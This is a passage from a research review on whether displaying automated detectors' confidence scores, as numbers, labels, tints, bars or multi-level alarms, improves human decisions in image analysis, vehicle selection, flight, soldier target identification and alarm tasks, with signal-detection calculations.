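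The experiment also changed the system's stated reliability and its actual accuracy together. Analysts who heard that the system was 80% reliable saw rectangles that were right 80% of the time. They might have behaved in much the same way without hearing the number, just by judging the rectangles for themselves.

Setter and colleagues expected confidence figures for individual objects to be more useful. They reasoned that if high-confidence rectangles usually mark real targets, an analyst who becomes more willing to accept those rectangles, but not others, should find more targets without a matching rise in false alarms. These figures would not help with a high-scoring mistake such as the container at the depot.

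The same Haifa group compared displays of this kind with one that had no confidence information. Radar analysts saw the system's confidence in each object as a number, as a shape, or not at all, with only a plain ellipse around the object. The three displays produced no major differences in targets found, false alarms or d′. Analysts made slightly fewer false alarms with the plain ellipse, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

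The analysts appeared to notice the confidence levels, because they marked fewer real targets and fewer false ones as the system's confidence went down. But this pattern alone doesn't prove that they used the information. If low-confidence objects also looked less like targets, analysts would have marked fewer of them without seeing any confidence figure.

### How much could a figure add?

Even an analyst who uses a confidence figure perfectly may gain only a little from it. *Human fusion of image and numeric information in machine-aided target recognition* (Entin, MacMillan and Serfaty, 1994) treated the picture and the machine's number as two pieces of evidence that a person has to combine. In a Bayesian model, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its quality.

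Suppose an analyst can tell right boxes from wrong ones with a d′ of 1.5 by looking at the picture, and the figure alone would give a d′ of 1.0. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the best combination gives

d′ = √(1.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.8

Accuracy rises from 77% to 82% if there are equal numbers of right and wrong boxes and no bias towards either answer. The real gain will usually be smaller, because shadows, trees and other things that make an object hard for software to identify often make it hard for people too.

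Getting this gain requires the right weights, here 1.5 for the picture and 1.0 for the figure. Suppose the figure then becomes random, perhaps because the software has moved to terrain it can't handle, but the analyst goes on giving it the same weight. The result is

d′ = (1.5 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 0) / √(1.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.25

and accuracy falls to 73%, four points below what the analyst would have scored without any figure. A useful figure and a useless one can therefore move accuracy by similar amounts in opposite directions. Entin and colleagues fitted a version of the Bayesian model to people's actual detection rates, and found that they did not adjust their reliance on the numbers appropriately when the quality of the numbers changed relative to the pictures.

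Effects this small are easy to miss. If confidence figures raised accuracy by four points on average, and individual gains had a standard deviation of eight points, the average gain in an experiment with 12 people would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. Such an experiment would often fail to find a statistically significant benefit even though the benefit was real.

The effect of the advice itself is clearer. Gastelum (2020) led a Sandia experiment in which people searched for a perfect letter T, sometimes with simulated software output that the researchers chose by hand to control its mistakes. People without help found the T in 74% of the images that contained one. When the output correctly marked the T, they found it in more than 90%, and their average time fell from 4.3 seconds to under 2.9. When the output missed the real target and also marked a false one, accuracy fell slightly,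 from 71% to about 68%.

*When Does Seeing Become Believing?* (Matzen, 2022) describes another experiment in the programme, which varied how often the imitation software's advice was right, from 50% to 95% of cases. As the software improved, the 210 participants became more accurate overall but worse at catching its remaining errors, which is where a designer would hope a confidence figure could help.

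The Sandia team then tested confidence figures in a visual search task. They compared appropriate figures with random ones, with figures that were too high or too low, and with no figures at all. Random figures probably made people less accurate, as they would in the Bayesian example. Non-random figures probably helped people stay accurate over the course of the task, compared with no figures. But people did no better with appropriate figures than with figures that were too high or too low.

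This last result is plausible because poorly calibrated figures can still rank cases in the right order. If the biased figures at Sandia did so, people could have used them to decide which cases to check.

### Does the benefit depend on the system?

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested confidence displays with classifiers that were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. They recruited 135 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person sorted 192 photographs, distorted by varying amounts of visual noise, into 16 categories such as bear, boat and truck. Participants gave an initial answer, saw advice from one of the three classifiers, and gave a final answer. The program then showed them the correct answer.

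About half the participants saw only the classifier's top answer, highlighted in a fixed shade of green. The others saw all the answers it rated plausible, with darker green for higher confidence. In every group, people were more accurate on average after seeing the advice than before, even with the classifier that was less accurate than they were.

The confidence display had different effects with different classifiers:

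| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer, with display | Odds of changing the first answer, with display |
|---|---|---|
| A, worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B, about as good | No significant change | 41% higher |
| C, better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

A change in odds is not the same as a change in percentage points. If people were 70% accurate without the display, 23% lower odds with the worst classifier would mean about 64% accuracy, and 14% higher odds with the best would mean about 73%.

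With classifier C, people changed their answers less often when they could see its confidence, but ended up more accurate. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the display helped people who were sure of their own answer keep it when the classifier was unsure. Without the display, those people may have deferred to the classifier because they had learned it was usually right.

Classifier A is closer to the case that should worry an intelligence agency. The researchers trained classifiers B and C on noisy pictures, but A had been trained earlier on ordinary photographs. It was therefore working in conditions its training had not covered, much like a detector after a change in weather or terrain. It also had the largest gap of the three between stated confidence and accuracy. People who saw its confidence changed more answers and got fewer right, which suggests that they accepted more of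 its mistakes.

Classifier A was both the least accurate and the worst calibrated, so the experiment can't establish that poor calibration caused the harm. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge this and propose varying accuracy and calibration separately.

The confidence display also gave people several possible answers, while the other group received only one. Someone shown "bear" in dark green and "dog" in light green could switch to "dog", which the other group would not have seen highlighted. Some of the extra switching with classifiers A and B may have come from the added suggestions. So this experiment, like Zelnio and Fendley's, does not fully separate the effect of the confidence figure from the effect of the advice. A cleaner test would show everyone the same single answer and vary only whether its shade indicated confidence.

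The estimates may also be imprecise. Only 20 to 24 people saw each combination of classifier and display, and each person saw just one. The analysis accounted for how noisy each picture was, but the paper describes no adjustment for each person contributing 192 answers. A few unusually skilled people in one group could have produced part of a 14% difference in odds, but the larger differences in switching are harder to explain that way.

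Those differences matter most for classifier B, which was about as accurate as the people using it. When people could see its confidence, they were clearly more willing to change their minds, but their final answers were not measurably more accurate.

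## Why can a confidence figure change decisions without improving them?

A confidence figure can make people more willing to accept some advice and to reject the rest. This makes them more accurate only if enough of the advice they start rejecting is wrong. In the cleanest test so far, people responded to the system's confidence but were no more accurate than people who never saw it.

### The vehicle experiment

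*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* ran that test with 131 students, who each chose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions. For each mission, students had up to 25 seconds to compare two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain on the route could change its value. A program recommended one vehicle, and the student accepted its choice or took the other. The program was right 75% of the time, and students learned the correct answer after every mission.

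For 67 of the students, each recommendation carried a label showing that the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Each label appeared on half the recommendations. Tatasciore and colleagues told these students that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and both figures were accurate. The other 64 students received the same advice without labels. Many of the image experiments lack such a comparison group.

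Overall, the labels made no significant difference to any measure, including decision time, workload, trust and perceived usability. Students with labels accepted 89% of the right advice and rejected 72% of the wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for students without them. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 85% with labels and 84% without. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without.

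The picture changes when the two labels are separated:

| | No label | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| d′ | 1.99 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.3 | 12.0 | 10.3 |

Students rejected more of the program's advice, both right and wrong, when it displayed lower confidence. They also took longer and found the work harder. Their overall tendency to accept or reject advice (response bias, c) differed clearly between the two confidence labels, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) did not.

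The labels look less useful when compared with unlabelled advice. Students who saw labels treated "somewhat confident" advice almost exactly as the other group treated advice with no label. Most of the change came from the "highly confident" label, which made students less likely to catch a mistake. This did little harm, because each student saw only ten wrong recommendations with that label. Compared with the other group's rates, they accepted about one more wrong recommendation and about three more right ones. An intelligence agency might still dislike this trade-off, since analysts are least likely to double-check confident mistakes.

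The students also needed advice less than the people in many such experiments did. They were right 82% to 84% of the time in 20 practice missions without the program's advice, which made them more accurate than the program. The main test had no unaided missions for comparison.

### What the more detailed display did

Each student also used two versions of the interface, for 100 missions each. The simpler one showed how much weight the program gave each factor. The more transparent one added bar charts of the program's calculations, including the conditions it had considered. For example, if the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. Some charts contained errors that did not affect the recommendation, so students could not rely on rejecting the advice whenever they spotted an error.

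| | Simpler display | More transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 |

One table in the original paper swapped the two acceptance rates, which made the simpler display look better. *Correction* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2025) fixes the error. The original paper's other results already agreed with the corrected rates, so its conclusions stand.

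Unlike the confidence labels, transparency raised d′, and the rates in the table imply that accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%. Students also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from accepting more right advice. Although the charts could expose the program's mistakes, students caught hardly any more of them. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* likewise found that a more detailed display increased acceptance of right advice without significantly increasing rejection of wrong advice.

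Even with their stronger leaning towards agreement, students agreed with the program slightly less often than would have been most accurate. With 75% of the advice right and a d′ of 2.15, the most accurate setting for c would have been about −0.51, and theirs was −0.39. The detailed display would still have helped if only half the program's advice had been right. If students had kept the same habits, they would have scored about 82% with the detailed display and 79% with the simpler one.

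Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped the two kinds of information would work together, with a low-confidence label prompting students to study the charts, but they found no sign of this. When the program was only somewhat confident, students rejected 74% of its wrong advice with the simpler display and 75% with the charts.

### When low-confidence advice is usually wrong

An earlier experiment found a benefit from confidence information. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator with software that helped them detect and handle aircraft icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the software was overall. The others also saw its confidence level, which changed with conditions. Each pilot flew 28 approaches.

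Pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they judged the software's accuracy better.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because low-confidence advice was less accurate in the pilot study than in the vehicle experiment. The pilots' software was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when it was low. In the vehicle experiment, even low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time.

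Suppose someone has to choose between two answers and knows nothing except the advice and its confidence. Half the cases are high-confidence and half low-confidence. Rejecting a piece of advice means choosing the other answer, so rejecting advice that is right 60% of the time gives a correct answer 40% of the time. The two obvious policies score as follows:

| Policy | 90% and 60% right | 89% and 25% right |
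|---|---|---|
| Accept all advice | 75% | 57% |
| Accept high-confidence advice, reject the rest | 65% | 82% |

The second policy scores (90 + 40) / 2 = 65% in the first column and (89 + 75) / 2 = 82% in the second. It lowers the score by ten percentage points with the vehicle program and raises it by 25 with the icing software. Some of the pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice. This was a good rule for them on average, but it also made them reject the quarter of that advice that was right.

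If a person has no other evidence and wants only to be accurate, a confidence figure changes their best decision only when it crosses 50%. A figure that varies between 60% and 90% may be perfectly calibrated and still give them no reason to act differently.

Detection software may remove many of the most useful confidence scores before the analyst sees them. At the depot, a threshold of 0.3 leaves three boxes with scores below 0.5 on the screen. If the scores were calibrated, each box would be more likely wrong than right, and the analyst could gain by rejecting them. A threshold of 0.5 hides these boxes, and the remaining scores look more like those in the vehicle experiment.

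The 50% rule also applies only when there are two possible answers. An analyst choosing among seven ship classes might do best to accept a label with a 25% chance of being right, because every other label could be less likely.

It also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose that accepting a wrong detection does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. An analyst should then accept only detections with at least an 80% chance of being right. If half of 100 detections have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 60% chance, accepting them all means 25 wrong acceptances, which cause 100 units of harm. Rejecting the 60% group leaves five wrong acceptances and adds 30 wrong rejections, which together cause 50 units. Accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, but the harm is halved. A confidence figure may therefore help someone choosing targets even if it doesn't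 help maximise accuracy.

The two experiments differ in other ways too. The pilots were professionals flying a demanding simulator, and their comparison group knew the software's overall reliability, while the students heard only that their program was "reasonably reliable". The arithmetic shows that the gap between 60% and 25% could account for the different results, but these other differences could also have contributed.

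### When people have evidence of their own

Analysts can usually see the image, and the students could compare the vehicles. Even a confidence figure that stays above 50% can therefore help them judge how much contrary evidence they should need before rejecting the advice.

Suppose a student notices something that is three times as likely to appear when the program is wrong as when it is right. This divides the odds that the program is right by three. Without a confidence label, a recommendation starts with a 75% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 1. The odds fall to even, so accepting and rejecting it are equally good. A "somewhat confident" recommendation starts at 1.5 to 1 and falls to 1 to 2, so the student should reject it. A "highly confident" one starts at 9 to 1 and falls to 3 to 1, so the student should still accept it.

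Signal detection theory can turn this into an estimate of how much the figure could improve accuracy. The next table gives the highest accuracy a person could reach with and without the figure when each of the two confidence levels applies to half the cases. It assumes that the person's own evidence and the confidence figure are related only in that both help indicate whether the advice is right.

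| Person's own evidence (accuracy without advice) | 90/60: no figure | 90/60: with figure | 89/25: no figure | 89/25: with figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 0 (50%) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82.0% |
| d′ = 1 (69%) | 77.7% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 83.5% |
| d′ = 2 (84%) | 87.3% | 88.8% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| d′ = 3 (93%) | 94.5% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 95.4% |

At 90/60, the confidence figure doesn't help a person who has no evidence of their own, and it helps a person with very good evidence only a little. It helps people between these extremes the most, but only by two or three percentage points. At 89/25, it helps people with little evidence of their own far more, and it still adds 5.5 percentage points for someone who is 84% accurate alone.

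The students' own accuracy puts them close to the d′ = 2 row. Perfect use of the labels would have improved their accuracy by only about 1.5 points and raised their overall d′ from 2.0 to about 2.2. The difference between the two groups had a standard error of about 0.15, so the experiment would probably have missed even that improvement. It was more likely to detect an effect of transparency, because each student used both displays.

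The students adjusted for the labels in the right direction, but only about a third as much as they should have. For someone with a d′ of 2, the best c is about −0.20 for 60% advice and −1.10 for 90% advice, a gap of 0.90, while the students' gap was 0.30. Feedback may not correct this sort of error, since *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not make them use advice more accurately.

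### Coloured dots

Some people seem not to use graded confidence at all. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked volunteers whether pictures of random dots contained more orange or blue. The dots were split roughly 52 to 48, so the task was hard. Before each picture, software that was right 93% of the time gave its answer. In two of the three experiments, the software also gave a number, such as 2.14, and the volunteers knew a higher number meant the answer was more likely to be right.

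The advice raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with the number, and by 0.55 in the experiment without it. The difference was far too small to suggest that the number helped. These are the approximate accuracies, with the last two rows calculated from Bartlett and McCarley's models of ideal use:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 84% |
| Person with advice, with or without the number | 90% |
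| Software alone | 93% |
| Best possible use of the advice alone | 95% |
| Best possible use of the advice and the number | 96% |

Even if the volunteers had used the software's advice ideally, the confidence figure could have added only about one point. They lost much more by using the advice itself badly. They leaned towards the software's answer only about half as far as its accuracy justified, and would have gained three points by accepting every answer it gave.

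Participants could have used the confidence figure without calculating anything, for example by accepting the software's answer when the figure was high and relying on their own judgment when it was low. The results showed little evidence that they did this. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored the figure to avoid the effort of remembering it.

A bare number like 2.14 is hard to interpret, so Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tried other formats, including likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and verbal descriptions. People performed about equally well with each format, but fell well short of ideal use of the automated advice. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also found poor use of advice, in a task closer to an image analyst's work.

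People have even less to gain from less reliable advice. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, by Bartlett and McCarley, found that software helped people when it was right 85% or 96% of the time, but not when it was right 60% of the time, which is how often the "somewhat confident" advice was right in the vehicle experiment. People came closer to ideal performance as the software became less reliable, but Bartlett (2018) explains in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* that this was only because the best strategy with poor advice is close to ignoring it.

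People may find it harder to adjust to an aid's reliability when it changes often. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, the aid's reliability affected people's performance less when reliability levels were mixed at random than when each level had its own block of trials. Confidence figures similarly vary from one detection to the next.

### Ships on a collision course

Confidence figures can also repeat what people already know. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 56 students steer a simulated ship away from another vessel. Software recommended a direction, and half the students also saw its confidence. The software's turn recommendations were right 75% of the time and were less reliable on harder problems:

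| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice right | Advice accepted, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The confidence figures had no significant effect. Students who saw them accepted 75% of the turn recommendations, compared with 72% for students who didn't, and kept about the same distance from the other ship. They accepted 61% of the wrong advice, compared with 51% without the figures. That difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that the figures helped students catch mistakes.

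The confidence figures were higher for more accurate advice, but they were much too close together. Advice that was always right appeared with at most 80% confidence, and advice that was right 60% of the time appeared with at least 65%. A student who took these figures literally would have had little reason to treat the easy and hard problems differently.

Students probably noticed the difference anyway. They accepted less advice on the hard problems, even though half of them never saw a figure. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that feedback taught students to distrust the software on those problems. If so, the figures mostly repeated what the students had learned from the problems. In the vehicle experiment, by contrast, the researchers assigned the labels at random among the right recommendations and among the wrong ones, so the labels contained information the students could not have learned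 by studying the mission.

Explaining the software's rules in advance seemed to do more. In another experiment, with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues changed the software to take account of navigation rules and told the students that it did. The students accepted 72% of its correct turn recommendations and 68% of its wrong ones. In an earlier experiment without that change, students accepted 66% of turn recommendations overall and 85% of the wrong ones. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the two versions, and the software had also changed, so the explanation may not account for all of the difference.

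### Reliability information for soldiers

Soldiers face a version of this problem when deciding whether to shoot. In some combat identification systems, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal, and a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target might be an enemy or a friend whose equipment has failed. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) and Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) studied how people use such systems and whether information about the system's reliability helps them rely on it appropriately.

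According to Bartlett and McCarley, both studies fit the same pattern as the coloured-dots task. People changed how readily they gave a particular answer, and the change was in the right direction but smaller than it should have been. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after a measure of response bias. It also appears in other tasks when targets become more or less common or when the rewards for different answers change.

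Even a perfect adjustment would have a limited effect. If a soldier assumed that 95% of the targets that do not reply are enemies and then learns that only 80% are, the soldier should want more evidence before firing at any of them, but still can't tell which ones are friends.

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on automated target recognition, researchers told some people whether the software tended to raise false alarms. This changed how their response bias varied with the software they used, but had no significant effect on their sensitivity. The software itself may not have helped them much. People were 81% to 82% accurate with it, compared with 70% in the first block without it and 84% in the second.

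## Does it matter how confidence is drawn on the screen?

The format of a confidence display matters most when it changes where people look or which detections they check. Putting the same figure in a different form seems to matter less. Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers, who judged the colour of dots, did about equally well with numbers, ratings and words. But they had nothing to search for, and an imagery analyst does. At the depot, box C, the container that scored 0.88, could appear in any of these ways:

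| Format | How box C might look | What the analyst has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Box | An outline around the container | Look where the outline points |
| Text alert | "Truck detected" | Search the whole image |
| Blurred surroundings | A sharp patch in a blurred image | Look at the patch, with little chance of searching elsewhere |
| Graded highlighting | A strong red tint | Start with the strongest tint and work down |
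| Number or word | "88%" or "highly likely" | Read it and decide how much it should count |
| Bar or row of dots | A bar 88% full, or nine dots out of ten | Judge a length or count |
| Alarm with several levels | A red light instead of an amber one | Apply a different rule to each colour |

The first three show only that the software detected something, while the rest also show how confident it was.

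### Soft highlighting

Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, tested the graded tint against boxes. They trained a neural network to find McDonald's restaurants in grey satellite images. The network estimated the probability that each patch of 100 by 100 pixels contained a restaurant. The researchers assigned that probability to the patch's centre pixel, smoothed the resulting map, and used it to colour each pixel on a scale from grey near 0 to fully red near 1. Each pixel kept its original lightness, so roads and roofs remained visible through the colour.

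The competing display had a red square wherever the smoothed probability peaked above 0.5, typically about six squares per image. Online volunteers then looked for the restaurants in three experiments:

| Task | People | Measure | No highlights | Boxes | Soft highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image has a restaurant | 84 | Wrong clicks per image | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| A third of images are empty; a buzzer follows each wrong click | 90 | Restaurants found | 44% | 63% | 71% |
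| A third of images are empty; one answer per image | 90 | Restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |

In the second experiment, soft highlights also helped people find restaurants that the network had scored below 0.5, which never got a box. But people took longer to decide that an empty image was empty, at 11.3 seconds compared with 9.6 seconds with boxes. An analyst whose images are nearly all empty would face that delay far more often than these volunteers did.

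The third experiment is closest to an analyst's work, because no buzzer corrected people as they searched. Average sensitivity (d′) was 2.07 without highlights, 2.45 with boxes and 2.60 with soft highlights. Both kinds of highlight clearly helped, but the difference between them was not quite statistically significant. Each person saw only 12 images per format, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. People with either kind of highlight also did better than the network alone, which had a d′ of about 2.0 to 2.2.

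The paper is inconsistent about false alarms in this experiment. According to its text, people marked more empty images when they had highlights. But its d′ values for all participants pooled imply that they marked fewer, with rates of about 22% without highlights, 11% with boxes and 9% with soft highlights. If the text is right, people found some of the extra restaurants because they were more willing to click.

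The soft highlights also showed more information than the boxes, including faint tints on places that scored below 0.5. That extra information may explain their advantage, and boxes with printed scores and a lower threshold might have done as well.

An earlier experiment by Kneusel and Mozer comes closer to isolating the effect of grading. They asked 41 people to find every 2 in a grid of 100 handwritten digits. In one version, simulated software made each digit darker the higher its confidence that the digit was a 2. The other version used only two shades, dark for scores above 0.5 and pale for the rest. People found more targets with the graded shades. The advantage was small to medium, and the software was fairly weak. Kneusel and Mozer also cite an experiment by Cunningham and colleagues that found a similar benefit from shading the rings around possible targets.

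These two kinds of soft highlighting carry different risks. In the digit task, a target that the software scored low faded into the background, so the display could hide what the software had missed. The satellite tint only added colour, so at the depot it would leave the truck under the net as visible as in the original image. But it would also make the container almost as red as the best-scoring trucks. The tint suits grey images better than colour ones, where it would cover colours the analyst might need. Kneusel and Mozer left open how much experts would benefit.

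### Text alerts, boxes and blur

Designers can blur everything except the detection instead of adding a box or tint to the picture. *Analysis Report* describes a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers committed to an analysis before seeing the data. In a simulated search at sea, 120 people received text alerts, boxes or blurred surroundings, on either a colour or a monochrome display. Many older surveillance systems still produce monochrome images. Participants searched without help, then with it, then without it again, so the researchers could check whether unaided skill had improved or declined.

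Each person used only one of the six combinations, so each combination had about 20 people. Comparing two groups of that size will reliably detect only a large difference, of around 0.9 standard deviations. Comparing the three formats across both displays gives about 40 people per format and lowers the detectable difference to roughly 0.6. The experiment is therefore more useful for checking whether one format is much worse than another than for ranking similar formats. None of its formats showed degrees of confidence in the software's output.

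*Effects of Clutter and Cueing Methods in AI-supported Visual Search*, a thesis from the University of Lübeck, compared drawing boxes around detected objects with blurring the background in aerial images. Its 20 participants did equally well with both methods in simple scenes. But blur is riskier when the software misses an object, because the blurred background might hide it completely, while an analyst using boxes can still search the rest of the image.

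### A bar or ten dots for soldiers

A soldier deciding whether to shoot has little time to study a tinted image or read a number. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested two displays meant to be read quickly. In virtual reality, 36 active-duty US soldiers watched a uniformed figure walk towards them along a street and used its camouflage to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy. They also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian. The researchers analysed results from 29 soldiers, excluding those who felt unwell, performed very poorly, had incomplete data or seemed drowsy.

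A box always surrounded the figure. In one block of trials, the display added nothing else. In the other two, the software's estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy appeared above the box, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

Gardony and colleagues expected both displays to reduce errors and the dots to work best, because people often understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. Errors depended instead on how well soldiers could see the target. Soldiers were wrong about 40% of figures that started 75 metres away and 30% of those that started at 50 metres. They were wrong 48% of the time, close to guessing, when the camouflage was an almost even blend of the two patterns, and 27% of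 the time when it was purely one or the other.

The displays did seem to change decisions about distant figures with pure patterns. This table shows how often soldiers were wrong about purely patterned figures, according to the answer they gave:

| Display | Near, called enemy | Near, called friendly | Far, called enemy | Far, called friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
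| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

When soldiers saw only the box, they were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, so they were wrong less often when they did. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to training in avoiding friendly fire. With the bar or dots, soldiers were no longer as cautious about distant figures, and 33% to 39% of those they called enemies were friends, about twice the share with the box alone.

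The researchers conclude that soldiers trust the software more when they can't see well. That makes sense if the software is more accurate than they are, but here its estimate was also at its worst when the figure was far away. Soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, before a walking figure could have come much closer, so they may have relied on the display when its estimate was least accurate.

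The evidence for this change is weak. For errors on distant figures called "enemy", the 95% intervals overlap, running from 6% to 34% with the box and from 20% to 47% with the dots. The paper's interval for the bar, 1% to 22%, must be a misprint, because it does not contain the estimate of 39%. Even with the box alone, the interval for the difference between "enemy" and "friendly" errors at long range just includes zero.

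The plain box also didn't indicate whether the figure was an enemy, so this experiment, like several of the image experiments, can't separate the effect of showing confidence from the effect of giving advice.

### Numbers, words and pictures

Intelligence agencies express uncertainty in their reports with standard phrases such as "highly likely", each of which stands for a range of probabilities. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, compared these phrases with two graphic alternatives, the darkness of a line and its thickness. They showed 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets charts that linked people to an insurgent group, and asked them to estimate from the phrase or line how likely each person was to be a member.

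The researchers scored how closely the estimates rose with the intended probability, where 1 is perfect. This is a different measure from d′. Phrases scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72, and only the difference between phrases and thickness was statistically significant. When the same item appeared twice, people repeated their estimate 84% of the time with phrases, 63% with darkness and 54% with thickness.

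Participants disagreed widely in all three formats. British guidance uses "remote chance" for a probability of about 2.5%, but participants' estimates ranged from 5% to 65%, with a median of 30%. Their median for "highly unlikely", which is supposed to mean a higher probability, was 10%. English was not their first language, which may explain some of these results, though NATO analysts often share reports across languages.

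Nobody told participants how to read the lines, and about a fifth did not treat darker lines as more likely. Dhami and colleagues accepted either direction when scoring darkness and thickness, so those scores would have been lower if dark had been defined as likely. A short key on the screen should fix most of this. The experiment left out percentages because agencies have long resisted them. But a detector already produces a number, and replacing it with "likely" introduces disagreement about what is meant.

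Showing a risk as a number rather than a picture can also change people's decisions. In *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues asked 98 online volunteers to imagine a cabin threatened by wildfire and decide whether to leave. The risk appeared either as a figure, such as "60 in 100", or as a grid of icons with that share coloured orange. People left more often when they saw the icons, especially at moderate levels of risk. Only four of the 98 made consistent decisions across all the formats.

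Small changes in the icons had large effects. In ordered grids of 100 icons, 25% of people left at a risk of 38% or 39%, and 42% of people left at a risk of 41% or 42%, where the orange icons began a new row. When the researchers scattered the orange icons at random, 60% of people left at a risk of 41% or 42%. People spent only about two seconds on each decision, too little time to count the icons.

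Whether the extra caution with icons helped people depended on the risk. With the payments in this experiment, leaving was the better choice whenever the risk was above 35%, so the caution would have earned people money at around 40% and cost them money at 20%. By contrast, Cheong and colleagues, whose task Matzen and colleagues adapted, found that people left more often with percentages than with maps, and made the correct choice more often. Under time pressure, though, they did much worse with percentages.

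Faint graphics may have the opposite effect from icons. In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that people evacuated less often when maps used transparency to show the risk, whatever the colour. Adding bold borders reduced the effect but did not remove it. Fading uncertain detections might therefore lead analysts to dismiss them more readily than the scores justify. With ten dots, rounding can make scores of 0.74 and 0.76 differ by a whole dot while 0.76 and 0.84 look the same.

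### Alarms with several levels

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a likelihood alarm has at least one level in between, such as an amber light for "possibly". In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested a likelihood alarm with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants decided whether to repair containers that the alarm had flagged, while also doing sums to order chemicals.

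Both kinds of alarm flagged 68 of every 100 containers, and 43% of those were faulty. The ordinary alarm showed red for all 68. The likelihood alarm showed red for 16, of which 88% were faulty, and amber for 52, of which 29% were faulty. The fault rates for red and amber fall on either side of 50%, unlike the rates for the two labels in the vehicle experiment, so the distinction should change what people do. With the ordinary alarm and no other evidence, the best policy is to ignore every alert, which leaves 29 faulty containers unrepaired. With the likelihood alarm, repairing the reds and ignoring the ambers reduces the errors to 17.

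People came fairly close to that policy. They repaired 99% of red alerts and 31% of amber alerts, compared with about two-thirds of alerts from the ordinary alarm. They made fewer wrong decisions and completed more orders correctly.

Some participants could inspect a container before deciding. Those with the ordinary alarm inspected 92% of the flagged containers. Those with the likelihood alarm inspected 92% of the containers flagged amber but only 37% of those flagged red. The two groups made about equally few mistakes, but the group with the likelihood alarm still completed more orders. When people could check the containers themselves, the extra alarm level mainly saved them time.

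*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, a follow-up by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk with 44 students, compared alarms with two, three and four levels, counting green as a level. Participants could not inspect the containers. They made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewest with four, but the earlier gain on the second task, handling orders, did not recur. The researchers suggest that people with the two-level alarm had already stopped responding to many of its alerts, so the extra levels could save them less time.

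The improvement came entirely from fewer unnecessary repairs. People missed about the same number of faulty containers with every alarm, which would disappoint an agency most concerned about missed targets. People with the four-level alarm also treated it much like a two-level one, repairing all 16 reds and 12 of the 18 ambers but only one of the 34 yellows. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might therefore have worked just as well.

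### Do graded alarms need a second task?

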